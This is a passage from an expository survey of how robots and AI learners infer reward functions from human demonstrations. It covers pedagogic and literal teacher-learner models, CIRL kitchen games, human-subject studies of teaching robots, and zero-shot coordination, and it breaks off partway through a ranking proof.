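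### What the teacher has to know about the learner

The simulated teacher in the grid experiment had a large advantage over most people because it had the learner's exact algorithm. It used the same maximum-entropy model to predict what the learner would expect, it had access to the features the learner used, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tuned η before the game began. People in the *Showing versus Doing* (2016) experiments changed their demonstrations in the direction that a model of teaching predicted, but the grid results show only what a very well-informed teacher can achieve.

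Even in the paperclip game, the incentive to teach doesn't determine what each demonstration should mean. Suppose the teacher and learner share a reversed code, in which two paperclips mean "make staples". A teacher with θ = 0.1 makes two paperclips, the learner makes 90 staples, and they earn 81.2. With the natural code they would have earned only slightly more, 82.8, and neither would gain by abandoning the reversed code alone. But if the teacher used it with a literal learner, the learner would make 90 paperclips and they would earn 9.2. Hadfield-Menell found the same danger when a robot helps a person who is still learning which option is best. If the person uses her actions purely as signals, the two can learn as efficiently as possible, but they can also do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the signals differently.

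*Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh et al., 2019) measures how much a teacher loses by ignoring what kind of learner she has. The learner has preferences of its own, so the setting isn't a CIRL game. In one example, a self-driving car prefers highways for safety, while its teacher demonstrates the most fuel-efficient route. In the simulations, the learner moves around a grid where collecting a star earns a reward of 1, a plus sign 0.9 and a dot 0.2. It tries to match the teacher's feature totals but also prefers to avoid certain coloured squares.

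An expert teacher goes to the nearest star and keeps collecting it. If the star is near one of those squares, the learner can't copy her without getting too close, and it may end up collecting almost nothing. A learner-aware teacher heads for the plus sign instead, which is worth nearly as much and which the learner is willing to approach. Tschiatschek and colleagues compared the two kinds of teacher for five learners, each with more to avoid than the one before. The learners' average rewards over 10 random grids were:

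| Number of things the learner avoids | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher ignores the learner's preferences | 7.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Teacher takes them into account | 8.00 | 7.20 | 4.86 | 3.15 | 1.30 |

Knowing a learner's preferences makes no real difference if it will copy anything, but an expert demonstration is almost worthless to any of the other learners. Demonstrations adapted to a learner's preferences are better, though they may still teach it something false, because a teacher who only collects plus signs gives it no reason to think stars are worth more. If someone later removed the coloured squares, a learner that had taken the teacher's behaviour at face value would presumably go on collecting plus signs.

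A teacher who doesn't know the learner's preferences can discover them by watching it act. Tschiatschek and colleagues had the teacher give a demonstration, see what the learner did, and then adjust the next one. When the learner had two things it strictly had to avoid, it earned a reward of 3.94 with a teacher who ignored those limits, 1.68 with a cautious teacher who assumed it had all six possible limits, and 7.62 with one who knew its preferences exactly. One adaptive method reached 7.50 after three rounds but later fell to 6.85, which the researchers attribute to approximations in their simulation. A slower one reached 6.14 after three rounds and 7.64 by the end. They note that without feedback from the learner, the teacher can't in general do better than ignore its preferences. Someone who records all her demonstrations before the machine does anything usually has no such feedback.

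Teacher and learner may also have to adapt to each other at the same time. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play many rounds without having agreed on what the person's actions signal. In each round the person knows what she wants, which may have changed since the last round. The assistant sees only what she does and, after it has acted, how much reward they both received, which a learner in ordinary IRL doesn't see. Every action both earns reward directly and gives the assistant information, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues see the tension between the two as the core of the problem.

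Checking every pair of strategies quickly becomes impractical. With 10 possible preferences and three actions for each player, there are already about 1.6 million pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms whose average reward, over enough rounds, is guaranteed to approach at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists believe. This is a worst-case limit, and particular games can be much easier. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that most earlier experiments used games with about ten possible rewards or fewer, and describes a method for an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰.

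The guarantee requires the assistant to adapt quickly when the person changes what her actions mean, and the person to make such changes rarely enough for the assistant to keep up.

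## Do people teach this way, and do they understand the learner they are teaching?

People demonstrate a task differently when someone is going to learn from them, mostly in the ways a model of teaching predicts. They are much worse at working out how a machine learns, so they may adapt their demonstrations to a learner unlike the one they are teaching.

### Showing a task and doing it

*Showing versus Doing* tests a model in which the teacher chooses each path with probability

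$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j')^{\alpha}}$$

Here *j* is a path, R is the reward she wants to teach, and P_observe is the probability that a literal learner would assign to R after watching her take that path. She picks a path at random when α = 0 and follows the proportional rule for H1 when α = 1. As α grows, she settles on the path that would make the learner most confident in R. To teach "even numbers" with three examples, she would prefer 2, 18 and 202 to 2, 2 and 2, although a random draw is equally likely to produce either set.

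The formula includes no penalty for the path the teacher takes. It only limits how long her paths can be and rules out those that someone simply doing the task would almost never take. The model therefore predicts that she will sometimes walk in circles to show the learner something.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded one because of missing data. Each person moved around a grid with three marked squares and knew which one held the reward. People in the "do" group earned a bonus for reaching it, while those in the "show" group earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

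Any path that ends at the reward reveals its location, but some paths reveal it sooner. Suppose the reward is up and to the right, and another marked square is in the lower right corner. Someone who goes right first initially seems to be heading for the corner, so a good teacher goes up first. The show group took the more informative route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the do group (p < 0.001). Even so, the show group passed up that route about 40% of the time.

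The teachers also swerved, which the model didn't predict. On the way to the square in the corner, they changed direction more than once on an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 in the do group. The researchers suggest that they did this to signal that they were now heading directly for the goal. If so, a learner that uses this model of the teacher wouldn't recognize the signal.

The second experiment is closer to inferring reward weights. The researchers recruited another 60 people and excluded two. This time the grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points). White tiles were always safe, and a yellow goal tile ended the round. Everyone knew which colours were safe. People in the show group also knew that someone else would watch their moves, without seeing the points, and then play on a different grid.

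People in the do group took efficient routes. Those in the show group wandered over several safe colours and went back and forth between them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the do group, and covered a wider mix of colours (entropy 0.50 versus 0.39).

Going back and forth makes sense if the learner is literal. Suppose a teacher can step on an orange tile or a white one and be equally well placed afterwards. With β = 1, she would choose orange half the time if it were safe and 12% of the time if it were dangerous. A learner who starts out 50% sure that orange is safe becomes 81% sure after she steps on it once and 95% sure after she does it again. If she walks straight to the goal over white tiles, the learner finds out much less.

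The researchers then gave the demonstrations to maximum-likelihood IRL, a standard algorithm that searches for the weights that make the observed behaviour most probable. The algorithm does not account for teaching, but the weights it inferred were closer to the true ones when the demonstrations came from the show group.

The two groups earned about the same total reward (p = 0.80). This was possible because extra steps in the game didn't reduce the reward, so the experiment doesn't measure how much reward people will give up to teach. The driver loses a unit of reward each time she deliberately takes the back streets, so she might not be willing to teach that way.

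Four of the five researchers returned to the subject in *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), which models a teacher who wants both to get a task done and to teach it, as when a father wants his daughter's shoes tied and also wants her to learn to tie them. They fitted the model to data from the same 58 people. Adding the teaching aim improved the fit greatly for the show group (χ² = 391.6 with 87 degrees of freedom) but not significantly for the do group (χ² = 100.8, p = 0.15). Within the show group, the improvement varied widely between people (mean 13.5, standard deviation 8.8), so some of them probably taught very little.

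Ho and colleagues also showed all 464 demonstrations to human observers, who judged which colours were safe. Seeing a demonstration from the show group multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14, but it raised their confidence about as much as a real attempt to teach did.

### What teachers believe about the machine

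The teachers in these experiments thought they were teaching another person. They could reasonably guess how a person would interpret a detour, but they might guess wrong about a machine. Ho and Griffiths (2021) point out in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that people change their behaviour in response to the system they are dealing with, so an engineer also has to consider how people will interpret the system. Engineers sometimes ask Ho and Griffiths for an up-to-date model of human behaviour to plug into a controller, and the two have to reply that no such model exists.

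Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot a sudoku-like puzzle with tokens of different colours, shapes and sizes. In each of up to 25 rounds, the teacher laid out three tokens and typed what she meant to teach. The robot ignored the text and learned from the tokens by fixed rules. It learned "blue" from three blue tokens and "unique shapes" from three tokens of different shapes. If a teacher typed that she was teaching "large" but laid out three small tokens, the robot learned "small".

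One group of 50 received feedback comparing what they had meant to teach with what the robot had learned, and scored 10.52 out of 13. A group told only whether the robot had learned anything scored 9.54, and a group with no feedback scored 8.88. The difference between the first two groups is about a third of a standard deviation and only just reached significance in a one-sided test. The difference between the first and third groups is more convincing, at a little over half a standard deviation (p = 0.003).

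None of the groups thought they understood the robot. When Richter and colleagues asked whether they had a correct mental model of how it learned, the groups' average answers were between 2.06 and 2.28 on a five-point scale, and the group that taught best gave the lowest rating. People also tended to agree that the robot had visual limitations, although it registered every combination that matched one of its concepts. The low ratings show that people were unsure but not necessarily wrong, and the researchers had designed the rules to be hard to work out. Still, the result suggests that people can become better teachers without feeling that they understand the learner any better.

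A teacher may also be wrong about what the learner perceives. *Show or Tell?* (2020) describes a cooperative game in which teacher and learner sometimes perceive things differently. This mismatch harmed teaching in words more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuances.

Left to themselves, people don't necessarily demonstrate at all. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of a cleaning robot and a robot arm at three stages of training, and asked how they would help each one learn. The 204 written answers fell into five broad strategies:

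- coaching the robot as it works
- re-engineering it, for example by adding sensors
- making the task easier
- leaving it to explore by itself
- leaving it alone because it has already mastered the task

People proposed five ways to communicate with the robots: demonstration, praise or punishment, specific corrections, facts about the surroundings, and deliberately holding back. Some wanted to give the cleaning robot a map, as if it could fit new facts into a picture of the room. Others judged a robot against its own past performance, and one wrote that its aim "has improved a lot". If a teacher praises a bad attempt because the last one was worse, a learner that treats praise as a rating of the attempt alone will wrongly conclude that the attempt was good.

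These answers show the variety of things people might try, but the study reports no effect sizes, and one researcher did most of the coding. Participants couldn't intervene in the videos, so their answers show only what they say they would do.

### When a teacher doesn't correct the robot

Many algorithms learn from a person who watches a robot and corrects it. These algorithms often assume that the person corrects every serious mistake and approves of anything left uncorrected. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people behave this way.

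In one experiment, 60 people supervised a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could take hold of the arm at any time to redirect it. The robot was on course to succeed in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and 25% for the other half. Its movements were efficient, exaggerated to reveal the destination early (known as legible motion), or misleading. Ten people saw each of the six combinations of success rate and movement style.

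The researchers expected people to trust the better robot and let more of its mistakes pass. The opposite happened:

| | Worse robot (25% success) | Better robot (75% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Coming failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Coming successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Both differences were statistically significant. When the movements were legible, people also stepped in earlier with the better robot, with 16% of its path left compared with 4% for the worse one. The test for this difference treated about 1,950 corrections by 60 people as independent, so it probably overstates the certainty. Legibility did not significantly change how accurately people predicted failure. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

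With the worse robot, it would be a serious mistake to treat every uncorrected movement as approved. The rates in the table imply that about a quarter of those movements were heading for failure, compared with about 1% for the better robot. (The paper reports 4.1% and 7.1%, which are hard to reconcile with its other figures.)

As a robot improves, one person's standards may change in the way these groups' standards differed. She would then start to correct small errors that she used to ignore. A learner that assumes her standards are fixed could infer that she now cares more about precision, when only her expectations of the robot have changed.

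### Can people learn to teach a machine?

In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) tried to correct people's ideas about a learner by training them. Their 20 participants taught a robot arm to reach a point by giving a reward to each of eight movements. Giving rewards is a different task from giving a demonstration, but people can just as easily misunderstand how the machine will use the information. The true reward depended on the arm's distance from the target and the size of the movement, not on the movement's direction. Someone who thinks of a reward as praise would probably give a high one to a big movement that lands on the target. In one training example, such a movement deserved the lowest reward on the scale, because the reward function discouraged large movements.

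Ten people practised with the ideal reward displayed next to their own, and ten practised without it. In the guided group, the error in the rewards fell by 83% on the practised task and by 64% on a new task, which was to reach a line instead of a point. The control group didn't improve significantly on either task.

The robot's movements improved too. After training, their distance from the ideal path was 89% smaller on the practised task (p = 0.013). It was 70% smaller on the new task, but the difference wasn't significant with so few people (p = 0.27). The new task matters more in practice, because a trainer can display ideal rewards only for a task whose true reward is already known. Sun and colleagues suggest that the robot's performance was a poor measure on the new task because several policies earned the same total reward.

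### Exaggeration

People may work hard to teach a robot that isn't learning anything. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of them, the robot's gaze or responsiveness made it look as if it was learning. That appearance alone led people to change their demonstrations, exaggerate their actions and adjust their timing, although none of this affected what the robot did later.

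In other studies, people had to finish teaching before the robot learned anything, as is usual when IRL learns from recorded demonstrations. Dallas and colleagues report that these teachers tended to give redundant demonstrations because they couldn't see what the robot still needed. The review covers a selection of papers and doesn't pool their effect sizes, so it is evidence that people exaggerate, but it can't be used to estimate how often or by how much.

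Exaggeration can help if the teacher knows how the learner will respond to it. Otherwise she may exaggerate too much. Suppose the driver with two routes to the station wants a navigation system to learn how much she dislikes turns. The main road is worth 1 unit more to her than the back streets, so with β = 1 she would normally take it on 73% of mornings. But the system did not seem to respond to her first few trips, so she decides that it registers only half of any preference she shows. To compensate, she drives as if the main road were worth 2 units more, and takes it on 88% of mornings.

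In fact the system treats her driving as ordinary driving rather than teaching, so it infers a penalty of 0.67 per turn instead of 0.5. On another trip, she could save three minutes by taking a route with five extra turns. She would prefer that route, because the time saved adds 3 units to her reward and the turns subtract only 2.5. The system subtracts 3.33 for the turns, so it sends her on the slower route.

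She might notice the mistake and go back to driving normally, but that wouldn't immediately correct the weights, because a learner that assumes her policy is fixed would pool all her trips. After equal numbers of exaggerated and normal mornings, it would still infer a penalty of 0.57.

She could also make the opposite mistake. Dallas and colleagues warn that teachers may overestimate how much a robot has learned when it appears to be learning continuously. If the driver thought the system had learned what she wanted, she might stop teaching it too soon, and its weights would stay close to their initial values.

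None of these studies measured how much a teacher's false beliefs about a learner shift the weights the learner infers. Richter and colleagues' robot learned concepts that were either on or off. Wang and colleagues' robot followed a fixed script, although people were told it was learning from them. Sun and colleagues' robot did learn numerical weights, for predicting the long-term value of each movement, but the study reported errors in the rewards and in the robot's performance, not in the weights.

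The second experiment in *Showing versus Doing* comes closest, since an algorithm inferred reward weights from what real teachers did. But it didn't measure what the teachers believed about the learner. The researchers also didn't let the algorithm assign a positive weight to any coloured tile. When orange tiles were safe, their true weight was zero, so the algorithm couldn't overestimate that weight however long a teacher stayed on them. Without that limit, a literal learner that saw a teacher keep returning to orange tiles when white ones were just as good could easily infer that orange had a positive weight.

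## What does a learner gain by reading a demonstration as a lesson?

A pragmatic learner assumes that its teacher is acting in order to teach it, so if she keeps returning to an orange tile, the learner can take this as a message that orange is safe. It also learns from what she doesn't do, because it expects her to have chosen a demonstration that makes her meaning clear.

### The grass example, level by level

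In the grass example, the learner starts with even odds that it may walk on the grass as well as the pavement. Milli and Dragan build every higher level of teacher and learner by applying two rules in turn:

$$P^{R}_{k}(\theta \mid d) \propto P^{H}_{k}(d \mid \theta), \qquad P^{H}_{k+1}(d \mid \theta) \propto P^{R}_{k}(\theta \mid d)$$

Here *d* is the demonstration, θ is whether grass is allowed, and *k* is the level. The left rule is Bayes' rule with an even prior, and the right one is the proportional rule for H1, applied at every level.

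Suppose the teacher takes the pavement. H0 would do that half the time if grass were allowed and always if it weren't, so R0 puts the probability that grass is allowed at

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

If she had walked on the grass, R0 would have been certain that it was allowed. H1 takes both reactions into account. When grass is allowed, walking on it would bring R0's probability for the truth to 1, and taking the pavement would bring it to 1/3. She divides her choices in that proportion, so she walks on the grass 3/4 of the time and takes the pavement 1/4 of the time. When grass isn't allowed, she still always takes the pavement. R1 expects this teacher, so when it sees her on the pavement it calculates

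$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1} = \frac{1}{5}$$

Repeating the two rules gives the remaining levels. The last column shows the average probability that each learner assigns to the truth when its teacher is at the same level.

| Level | Chance that the teacher takes the pavement when grass is allowed | Learner's probability for "allowed" after seeing pavement | Average probability given to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
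| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 67% |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 80% |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/7 | 86% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/9 | 89% |

The odds against grass being allowed start at 2 to 1 and rise to 4 to 1, 6 to 1 and 8 to 1. At this pace, R49 is the first learner to put the probability of "allowed" below 1%. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018) use the same two-by-two case as an example in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*. In the limit, the teacher always walks on the grass if it is allowed, and the learner is certain of the truth whatever the teacher does. They prove that the process converges for any finite set of demonstrations and hypotheses, though the learner does not always end up certain.

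Only part of the gain at level 1 comes from the learner. R0 gives the truth an average probability of 75% when H1 teaches it, up from 67% with a literal teacher. Replacing R0 with R1 raises the average to 80%. Both learners make the same best guess when they see the teacher on the pavement, which is that grass is probably off limits.

The extra confidence matters when the stakes are uneven. Suppose a shortcut over the grass is worth 3 to the learner if grass is allowed and −1 if it isn't. R0 puts the probability that grass is allowed at 1/3, which makes the shortcut worth 0.33 on average, so it takes it. R1 puts the probability at 1/5, which lowers the average to −0.2, so it stays on the pavement, and it is right to do so if the teacher really is H1.

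### How noise limits the gain

The learner can reach certainty only because the teacher never walks on forbidden grass. If H0 did so by mistake 1% of the time, the learner's confidence would never exceed 91% under the same two rules. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto prove that the end point changes continuously with the starting model, so a small enough change has a small effect, but here a 1% error rate lowers the learner's maximum confidence by nine percentage points.

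When both choices are noisy, the recursion can add little, as in the drive to the station. A literal learner with β = 1 that sees the driver take the main road assigns an 86% probability to her disliking turns. If R1 assumes that she teaches by the proportional rule, it assigns only 84%, because under that rule a driver who doesn't mind turns would take the main road 15% of the time instead of 12%. R1 does slightly better than the literal learner when the driver takes the back streets. Averaged over both kinds of driver and both routes, the probability assigned to the truth is 69.2% for the literal learner and 70.0% for R1.

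If R1 instead assumed that she always picks the more informative route, R1 would be completely certain after a single trip. The gain from the same trip can therefore range from almost nothing to the largest possible, depending on how consistently the designer expects people to teach.

### Teaching while getting a job done

H1 in the grass example cares only about what the learner believes. In a CIRL game, the teacher also wants to finish the job, so she should teach only as much as it helps. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, build this into the teacher model. Leaving out the robot's current move, which the teacher sees before she acts, the two central equations are

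$$P(a \mid s,b,\theta) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,b,a)\big), \qquad b'(\theta) \propto P(a \mid s,b,\theta)\; b(\theta)$$

Here *b* is the learner's belief about θ before the teacher takes action *a*, and *b′* is its belief afterwards. Q is the total reward the pair can expect, including the reward from what the learner does after updating its belief. This makes the problem circular, because the teacher's choice depends on how the learner will interpret it, which in turn depends on how she chooses. Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point, where the teaching rule and the interpretation are consistent with each other, and calculate it backwards from the last step of the task.

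In their example, a person in a kitchen wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. Someone who wanted salad would have chopped spinach to correct or confirm the robot's belief, so a pragmatic robot concludes that she wants soup and helps her make it. A literal robot sees the same actions but fails to infer the right recipe.

Fisac and colleagues then calculated how often a person and a robot would make the right dish out of four, with the robot equally unsure about all of them at the start:

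| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal teacher and literal learner | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic teacher and pragmatic learner | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

When the teacher acts almost at random, the learner has little to interpret. At β = 5 the pair's success rate more than doubles, but we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement comes from the learner, because the teacher's behaviour changes too. The model also assumes that the teacher can work out what the learner believes, and treats any misjudgement she makes as noise.

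### A faster way to solve the game

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made these games easier to compute. An older method treated the pair as a single planner. At every step, the planner had to choose one action for the robot and a rule specifying the person's action for each θ she might have. With two ingredients, she has three options at each step, including doing nothing, so there are 9 possible rules for two recipes and 729 for six.

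Malik and colleagues avoid searching through the rules by using the fact that the person already knows θ. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task using a Bellman update, which calculates the value of a decision from the value of what comes next. For each plan the robot might follow, including its response to every action she could take, the algorithm calculates the value of each of her actions under each θ. These values determine her best action, so the algorithm only has to search over the robot's actions. It can also replace her best action with a Boltzmann choice, or any other noisy choice that depends only on those values.

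For three recipes, the new method took 0.11 seconds and the old one took 395 seconds, making the new method about 3,500 times faster. With four or more, the old method ran out of memory.

Some actions in the CIRL solutions serve only as signals. In one game, the person wants either a sandwich or soup, and the robot begins by preparing meat. A literal teacher who wants soup might prepare any of the ingredients, including some that also suit a sandwich. In the CIRL solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting gets nothing done, but the robot can infer from it that she wants a sandwich, because she would have prepared tomatoes for soup. In Fisac and colleagues' kitchen example, waiting meant soup, because the meaning of an action depends on what else the teacher could have done.

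A simulation with three ingredients and four recipes separates the teacher's contribution from the learner's. In each column below, the learner has the right idea of how rational the teacher is:

| | Perfectly rational teacher | Noisy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Literal teacher, literal learner | 70% | 48% |
| Pedagogic teacher, literal learner | 100% | 75% |
| Pedagogic teacher, pragmatic learner | 100% | 97% |

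When the teacher is perfectly rational, her teaching alone is enough for the learner to get every recipe right. When she is noisy, her teaching adds 27 points, and the learner gains another 22 by reading her demonstrations as lessons.

Malik and colleagues also tried both kinds of robot with 12 people in what they call a very preliminary study. Each person cooked four rounds with each virtual robot, one each with two, three, four and five possible recipes. The researchers picked the recipe at random and told people which robot expected to be taught. Overall, people did only marginally better with the CIRL robot (p = 0.08). They did clearly better with it when there were five recipes, but that result rests on 12 attempts with each robot. Ten of the 12 people preferred the CIRL robot. Many said they behaved much the same with both, and one said she always tried to eliminate the wrong recipes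 as quickly as possible. If most people do this, a robot that expects it has an advantage without anyone having to learn a new way of teaching.

### Learning from the examples a teacher passes over

The learner in the grass example could easily compare what the teacher did with what she might have done, because there were only two possibilities. But a learner with dozens of continuous reward weights can't list every possible reward. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to a learner that improves its weights a little at a time.

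In each round, the computer draws 20 examples at random. The learner reports its current prediction for each, and the teacher picks the one that she expects to bring its weights closest to the true ones. An ordinary learner adjusts its weights to fit the chosen example. The teacher-aware learner makes a second adjustment, towards weights that would explain why she chose that example over the others:

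$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\, g_{\text{chosen}} - 2\beta\eta^2\,\big(g_{\text{chosen}} - \bar{g}\big)$$

Here *w* is the list of weights and η sets the size of each step. The gradient *g* is the direction in which the error on an example grows fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. ḡ is the average gradient over the batch, weighted toward examples the learner thinks the teacher was likely to pick. At β = 0 the learner assumes the teacher picks at random, and the second adjustment disappears.

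Yuan and colleagues prove that a teacher-aware learner makes at least as much progress in a round as an ordinary learner if three conditions hold. The value of β must be large enough, the learner's own estimate must rank the chosen example as the most useful, and that example must point the weights more directly towards the truth than the runner-up does.

Tests of the method covered several tasks, including inverse reinforcement learning on an 8-by-8 grid with a separate reward weight for each square. The teacher-aware learner converged within 2,000 rounds, while an ordinary learner with the same teacher made limited progress in most tasks. The teacher-aware learner had an advantage even when it saw only one randomly picked example of those the teacher had not chosen.

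People could also teach the learner. On a 5-by-5 grid with good, bad and neutral squares, they saw ten arrows each round, each showing which way to go from one square, and chose the one they thought would help the learner most. The teacher-aware learner ended up with more accurate weights and earned more reward on all five maps. It did less well with people than with the simulated teacher it was designed for, and it gained nothing from a teacher who picked arrows at random.

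In the game, the learner could easily see what a person had passed over, because the other nine arrows were on the screen. With the woman driving to the station, the learner would have to work out which other routes she had considered.

### Breaking the inference ceiling

In Lazarski and Fisac's block game, a learner that reads a move as a lesson is certain to succeed where a literal learner is certain to fail. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall one needs one of them on top. A literal learner that initially gives the wide shape a 20% probability builds the tall one whatever the person does.

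This happens because a move that suits two goals can provide only so much evidence for either. Suppose the true goal θ* has *k* optimal first moves, the rival goal θ′ has *m*, and every move that is optimal for θ* is also optimal for θ′. A perfectly rational literal teacher chooses evenly among her optimal moves, so the probability of any one of them is 1/*k* under the true goal and 1/*m* under the rival. If the learner's prior probabilities are *b*(θ*) and *b*(θ′), Bayes' rule gives

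$$P(\theta^* \mid \text{move}) = \frac{m\, b(\theta^*)}{m\, b(\theta^*) + k\, b(\theta')}$$

This is the general form of the inference ceiling. For someone who wants the wide shape, *k* is 1 and *m* is 2, which gives the block game's 2*b*/(1 + *b*), so a prior of 0.2 rises only to 0.33. If the rival goal had ten optimal first moves (*m* = 10), the same prior would rise to 0.71, because a person with that goal would be much less likely to make this move. If *k* and *m* are equal, the prior doesn't change.

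The ceiling disappears after one round of the recursion. Take the prior of 0.2 again, and suppose the pedagogic teacher expects the literal learner to choose its own move by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. Lazarski and Fisac's formulas then give these expected rewards:

| | Start at the side | Start on top |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| She wants the tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

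Someone who wants the tall shape should start on top, because the learner will then put its own block in the wrong place only 12% of the time, compared with 34% if she starts at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape should still start at the side. Each goal now has its own best first move, so when R1 sees a perfectly rational teacher place a block at the side, it becomes certain that she wants the wide shape. It puts its own block beside hers and they earn the full reward of 2. (Lazarski and Fisac number the levels differently, so their R1, H2 and R3 are R0, H1 and R1 here.)

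They prove that this works in any game where the best signals for different goals don't overlap and sending them doesn't reduce the reward. In these games, the pair can earn as much as if the learner had known the goal from the start. The proof doesn't cover the paperclip game, where teaching sacrifices some reward, or games in which one action is the best signal for several goals. Their algorithm checks whether a game qualifies by going once through the combinations of goals, human actions and robot actions.

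The proof also assumes that the teacher is perfectly rational in the limit, which matters in practice. If her own β is 1, R1 gives the wide shape a probability of only 31% after seeing a block at the side, so it still builds the tall one. The probability passes 50% when her β is about 2.7 and reaches 95% when it is 10.

The signal depends on the teacher expecting the learner to make mistakes. If she thought a literal learner would never make one, she would expect to get the tall shape from either first move and would have no reason to start on top. If she imagines a learner with a β of 10, starting on top improves her expected reward by only 0.0025, and her own β would have to exceed 500 for R1 to build the wide shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that, when the prior for the wide shape is below one third, the rationality she needs grows exponentially with the reliability she expects from the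 learner.

The method was validated by calculating the learner's beliefs for different priors and levels of rationality, without human participants. So it isn't known whether people who want the tall shape would start on top. If they often started at the side, R1 would mistake an ordinary move for a lesson and build the wrong shape for them.

### Agreeing on what a signal means

In the block game, ordinary behaviour provides a natural code. Someone who wants the wide shape has no reason to start on top, so that move can only sensibly mean "tall". Lazarski and Fisac compare this to a focal point, a solution people choose without discussion because it stands out, such as meeting at noon.

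Other games have no such clue. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Most people would expect the colours to match, but the opposite code works just as well if both sides use it. If the learner's starting model doesn't connect either button to either object, the learner still gives each object a 50% chance after a press, and the two rules from the grass example keep the chance at 50% at every level.

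A teacher who always chooses the clearer signal would break the tie, but only by exaggerating whatever preference the learner already had. Suppose the literal learner thinks there is a 51% chance that the blue button means the blue object. The teacher will then always press the blue button for the blue object, and a pragmatic learner that expects this becomes certain of the code. If the person slightly favors the opposite code, the pragmatic learner will bring her the wrong object every time.

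The theory usually assumes that this problem doesn't arise. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (2017) starts both teacher and learner from the same table of how well each demonstration fits each hypothesis, which it calls a "common convention". For tables with as many demonstrations as hypotheses, Wang, Paranamana and Shafto count the possible ways to match each hypothesis with its own demonstration. The grass example has only one such matching, because walking on grass can't mean that grass is forbidden, while the button example has two. If there is only one matching, the recursion leads to perfect communication, but if there are *n*, the average probability given to the true hypothesis may be as low as 1/*n*.

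Machines that train separately have the same difficulty. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that learn to avoid collisions by practising with copies of themselves. Some learn to swerve left and others right, so robots from different training runs crash into each other half the time.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) proposes training each machine so that its strategy still works when someone relabels options that are otherwise identical. In one game, two players earn 1 if they both pull the same one of nine identical levers, 0.9 if they both pull a tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. Two players who each settled on one of the nine in separate training would match only one time in nine. Other-play chooses the tenth lever because it is the only one both players can identify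 without prior agreement.

A teacher could use the same principle by choosing a slightly worse demonstration with only one plausible meaning. But Treutlein and colleagues show that other-play can produce several equally good strategies that don't work together. The players then need a rule for breaking ties, which is another arbitrary convention. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) argues that removing arbitrary conventions also doesn't tell players what to coordinate on when options remain interchangeable during the task. It proposes that they use shared attention, so what both are looking at helps settle what they mean.

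## What goes wrong when a learner misjudges whether it is being taught?

A literal learner infers too little from a pedagogic teacher. In the grass example, it sees her stay on the pavement and still gives a one-in-three chance that grass is allowed, although she would probably have walked on the grass to show that it was. If the teacher is literal, a pragmatic learner can read too much into the same choice. It assumes she stayed on the pavement to show that grass is not allowed, when she may have done so only because the pavement was just as convenient. Milli and Dragan proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, the pragmatic learner's mistake is worse.

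### Ranking the four pairs

Let U(H, R) be the payoff that teacher H and learner R share, which can be the reward they earn or a measure of the accuracy of the learner's inference. By the theorem, a pedagogic teacher with a pragmatic learner gets the highest payoff, followed by a pedagogic teacher with a literal learner, a literal teacher with a literal learner, and a literal teacher with a pragmatic learner. Adjacent pairs in this ranking may tie.

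Each place down the order changes only one player, so the proof takes three short steps:

1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), assuming that R₁ is the best response to H₁. No other learner does better with her, and R₀ is one of the others.
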